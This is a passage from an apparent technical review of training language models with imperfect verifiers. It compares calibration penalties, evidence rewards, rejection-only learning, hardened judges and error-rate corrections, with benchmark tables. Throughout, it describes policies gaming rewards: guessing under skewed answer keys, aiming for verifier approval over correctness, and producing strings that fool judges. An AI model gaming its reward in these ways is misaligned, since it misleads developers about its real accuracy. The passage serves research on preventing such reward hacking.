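| HotpotQA accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics accuracy | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics calibration error | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Other data sets, accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other data sets, calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty only lowered its HotpotQA calibration error to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also aims to improve calibration without much loss of accuracy.

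The penalty leads models to state their confidence accurately, but it does not discourage guessing. Under the lopsided answer key, always saying "no" with 90% confidence scores 0.9² = 0.81, while the solver scores 0.85² ≈ 0.72. A guess with a 10% chance of being right still scores slightly more than an abstention, although the reader can now see that its confidence is low.

Damani and colleagues graded answers with exact matching and a mathematics checker, not a verifier that favors likely answers. A verifier of that kind would train the policy to predict whether an answer will be approved instead of whether it is correct. If the verifier accepts a familiar error 60% of the time, the reward is highest when the policy gives that error 60% confidence.

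### Rewarding evidence

A fact-checking policy can guess a label without finding the evidence for it. In Veri-R1, He and colleagues reduce the reward for such guesses. A correct "support" or "refute" earns 2 points if the policy cites all the evidence in the answer key, 1 point if it cites more than half, and nothing otherwise. The policy also earns up to 1 point for the overlap between its citations and the key, and 1 point for correct formatting.

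The method raised the share of claims given both a correct label and correct evidence by up to 30 percentage points. In an ablation, tying the label reward to evidence helped prevent reward hacking. The researchers tested on equal numbers of claims with each label, so a model could not raise its scores by always giving the same label.

The rule exempts "not enough info", because those claims often have no evidence to cite. If a third of the training claims have this label, a policy that always gives that answer earns an average label reward of 0.67 without searching. The researchers also kept only claims that GPT-4o judged and cited perfectly, about 70% of the total. This filter removes bad labels, but it may also remove claims whose true label a language model is unlikely to predict.

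Citing the right source does not prove that the policy used it. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, instead measure how much the evidence helps a second, frozen model to predict the correct answer. If $\ell(\varnothing)$ is that model's average loss per token on the correct answer given only the question, and $\ell(E)$ its loss when it also sees evidence $E$, the value of the evidence is approximately

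$$V(E) = \frac{\ell(\varnothing) - \ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}.$$

If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the value is 0.75. A passage has a value of zero if it leaves the answer as predictable as it was from the question alone. The policy builds a list of evidence and earns reward for adding a passage that raises the value, dropping one that lowers it, or linking two that have a higher value together.

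These are the overall scores on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents:

| Model | Reward for the answer | Answer and cited sources | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 48.8 |

The method depends on a correct answer key. If the key contains a familiar error, the policy earns reward for evidence that makes the error more convincing. MAVEN also rewards the final answer separately, and accepts any response that contains the correct answer as a substring. A guess or a list of several possibilities can earn that part of the reward.

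### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers make reliable rejections but unreliable approvals. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this difference on answers from Qwen3-4B:

| Verifier and benchmark | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers it rejects |
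|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Rule checks, ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model checking itself, OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The NOPO method lowers the probability of rejected responses without directly raising that of accepted ones. This effect weakens once a response is less likely than it was under the starting model. It also scales with the share of accepted responses in the group, so a group with none has no effect. Without this limit, the policy could replace one failure with another.

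After training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% for the starting model. But GRPO was much better on a single attempt, as these CodeContests results show:

| Attempts | Starting model | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

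NOPO therefore suits a developer who can check many attempts later, but not one who needs a good first answer. The gains were smallest on OlympiadBench, where the model checked its own work. NOPO reached 75.3% there, compared with 74.4% for GRPO and 73.8% for the starting model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly ahead. The measurements for the smaller model imply a J of only about 0.12, so there were few rejections to learn from.

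Learning from a verifier's rejections is safer than learning from its approvals only if it seldom rejects correct answers. On plausible swaps, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 3% of matching answers and 41% of familiar answers that did not match. If the two kinds were equally common, about 93% of its rejections would be right. On random swaps, GPT-4o rejected about 86% of each kind, so about half of its rejections would be wrong. NOPO would then suppress correct but unfamiliar answers as strongly as wrong ones.

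Even if every answer the verifier rejects is wrong, rejecting those answers does not remove an error that the verifier accepts. If the probability of the rejected answers is shared among the accepted ones in proportion to their existing probabilities, the result is the filtered model described earlier, in which a familiar error rose from 60% to 80%.

### Better verifiers and outside checks

Replacing the verifier with a more accurate one often helps less than its test scores suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a trained verifier that is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. Another study fine-tuned judges to reject strings that had fooled them, which cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. These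 judges, like the one Zhao and colleagues hardened against near-empty responses, learned to reject strange outputs rather than plausible wrong answers.

External checks have improved majority-vote training, which can treat a model's own common errors as correct answers. One method accepts the majority answer only if the proof assistant Lean can verify a proof of it. For one of three models, this gave an average score of 35.40 over nine benchmarks, almost the same as training on correct answers (35.56). However, Lean checks only the formal statement, so a mistranslated question can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim. Gupta and Joshi cite a precision of 84.5% for a pipeline that translates answers into formal statements before proving them.

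Another method runs code to check each response and gives confirmed responses more weight in the vote. In the earlier example, the wrong answer 12 beat the right answer 15 by six votes to three. Suppose the tool confirms two of the responses giving 15 and one giving 12, and each confirmed response counts as five votes. Then 15 wins by 11 votes to 10. Training with weighted votes beat training with ordinary majority votes on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, even though only 25% to 39% of the tool's confirmations were right. Discarding every unconfirmed response made results worse, probably because it gave the tool's many errors too much influence.

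A developer can also get correct labels for some problems. Labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Labeling a random 20% corrects only about a fifth of the wrong majority votes, and the other labels go to problems where the vote was already right. In one study, the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems, so well-chosen labels for 20% could correct most of those errors.

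### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, a formula can remove the average effect. One version replaces each verdict $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the corrected reward is 1.17 for an approval and −0.5 for a rejection. A right answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0. The correction becomes noisy as J, the denominator, approaches zero. GRPO's normalization would cancel the correction, so the algorithm has to apply it after normalizing.

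A second version, forward correction, needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers. Developers can estimate that rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejections to a small model for review. When a checker rejected answers because of their format, forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2. With unmodified verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report smaller gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward for one method and up to 6.7 points for another.

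Forward correction failed when the errors were the model's own. Zhu and Kang trained a model on mathematics problems, half of which had the model's own mistakes as reference answers, and gave forward correction the true error rate. Neither forward correction nor four other modified algorithms beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct reference answers. On database queries with real annotation errors, models trained with forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data.

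An average error rate cannot show which questions have the wrong reference. In the earlier example, J averaged 0.745 but was −0.2 on the unusual questions. Dividing by the average changes −0.2 to −0.27, so the correction pushes the model harder toward the familiar error. Zhu and Kang add that the model explored fewer alternatives, a pattern they call a "confirmation bias loop". Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong references.

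### Which remedies have faced plausible wrong answers

Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable approvals during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The table shows what kind of error each remedy has been tested against in training.

| Remedy | Training test | Plausible wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced questions | Reinforcement learning with correct labels | No, only guesses under a skewed key |
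| Paired questions | Supervised fine-tuning | Only verdicts that ignored missing evidence |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Reinforcement learning without labels | Partly, as users' wrong opinions |
| Mutual predictability | Preference training | Partly, as planted deceptive answers |
| Brier penalty | Reinforcement learning with standard checkers | No test with a biased verifier |
| Evidence rewards | Reinforcement learning with trusted answers | Only as guesses and misleading passages |
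| Learning from rejections | Reinforcement learning with partial checks | Yes, with weak gains when a model was the verifier |
| Hardened judges | Reinforcement learning, or fixed outputs only | No, only strange or near-empty outputs |
| Proofs, weighted votes and bought labels | Majority-vote training | Yes, the policy's own majority errors |
| Corrections from error rates | Reinforcement learning with random, format and label errors | Yes, and they failed |
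| Rechecked labels | Reinforcement learning on corrected data | Yes, for human annotation errors |
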